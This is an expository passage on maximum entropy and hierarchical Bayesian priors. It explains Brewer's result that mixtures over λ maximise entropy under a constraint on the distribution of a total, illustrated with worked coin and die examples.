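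### Constraining more than the expectation

In March 2026 the statistician Brendon Brewer discussed a concern about methods that put a prior on λ and average over it. The resulting mixture is no longer an exponential-family distribution, so it seems to lose its connection with maximum entropy.

Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, shows that the connection survives. The mixture does maximise entropy, but under a constraint on the whole distribution of a total or average, not only on its expectation. To see why, suppose we specify a probability for every possible total $T$. Each of these probabilities is the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 when the total is $T$ and 0 otherwise, so the usual method applies. Starting from equal probabilities for all sequences, the solution has the form

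$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\propto\; g(T) ,$$

where $g$ is whatever function gives the totals their required probabilities. Sequences with the same total are equally probable. A mixture over λ has this form too, because λ multiplies only the total.

Three tosses of a coin are enough to see the difference. If we require only that the expected number of heads be 1.5, maximum entropy makes all eight sequences equally probable, and two heads tell us nothing about the third toss. Now suppose we instead require that zero, one, two and three heads each have a probability of 1/4. Three heads can occur in only one way, so that sequence has a probability of 1/4. Two heads can occur in three ways, so heads-heads-tails has a probability of 1/12. After two heads, Bayes' theorem gives

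$$P(\text{third head}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = \frac{3}{4} .$$

This is Laplace's rule, which we can derive from maximum entropy without equating an expectation with a sample average. We treat the two heads as data, and the constraint describes what we believed before the first toss.

Brewer gives an example of a prior that looks harmless but implies a strong assumption about the average. It treats 100 unknown quantities as independent, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. Their average is then almost certain to be near 50, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Friedman and Shimony found the same unintended certainty in the die. Brewer removes it by treating the expected average as unknown and spreading belief evenly over its logarithm, which makes the average uncertain over a wide range.

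The user now has to choose a distribution for the total. Brewer notes that it is hard to find the $g$ that produces a particular distribution, so in practice people choose a prior for λ or the expectation and check what it implies. The check is worthwhile, as an example with three throws of a die shows. If every total from 3 to 18 is equally probable, two throws averaging 5 lead to an expectation of 4.42 for the third and a 36% probability that it is a six. But the same assumption gives three sixes in a row a probability of 1 in 16 before any throws, compared with 1 in 216 for a fair die.
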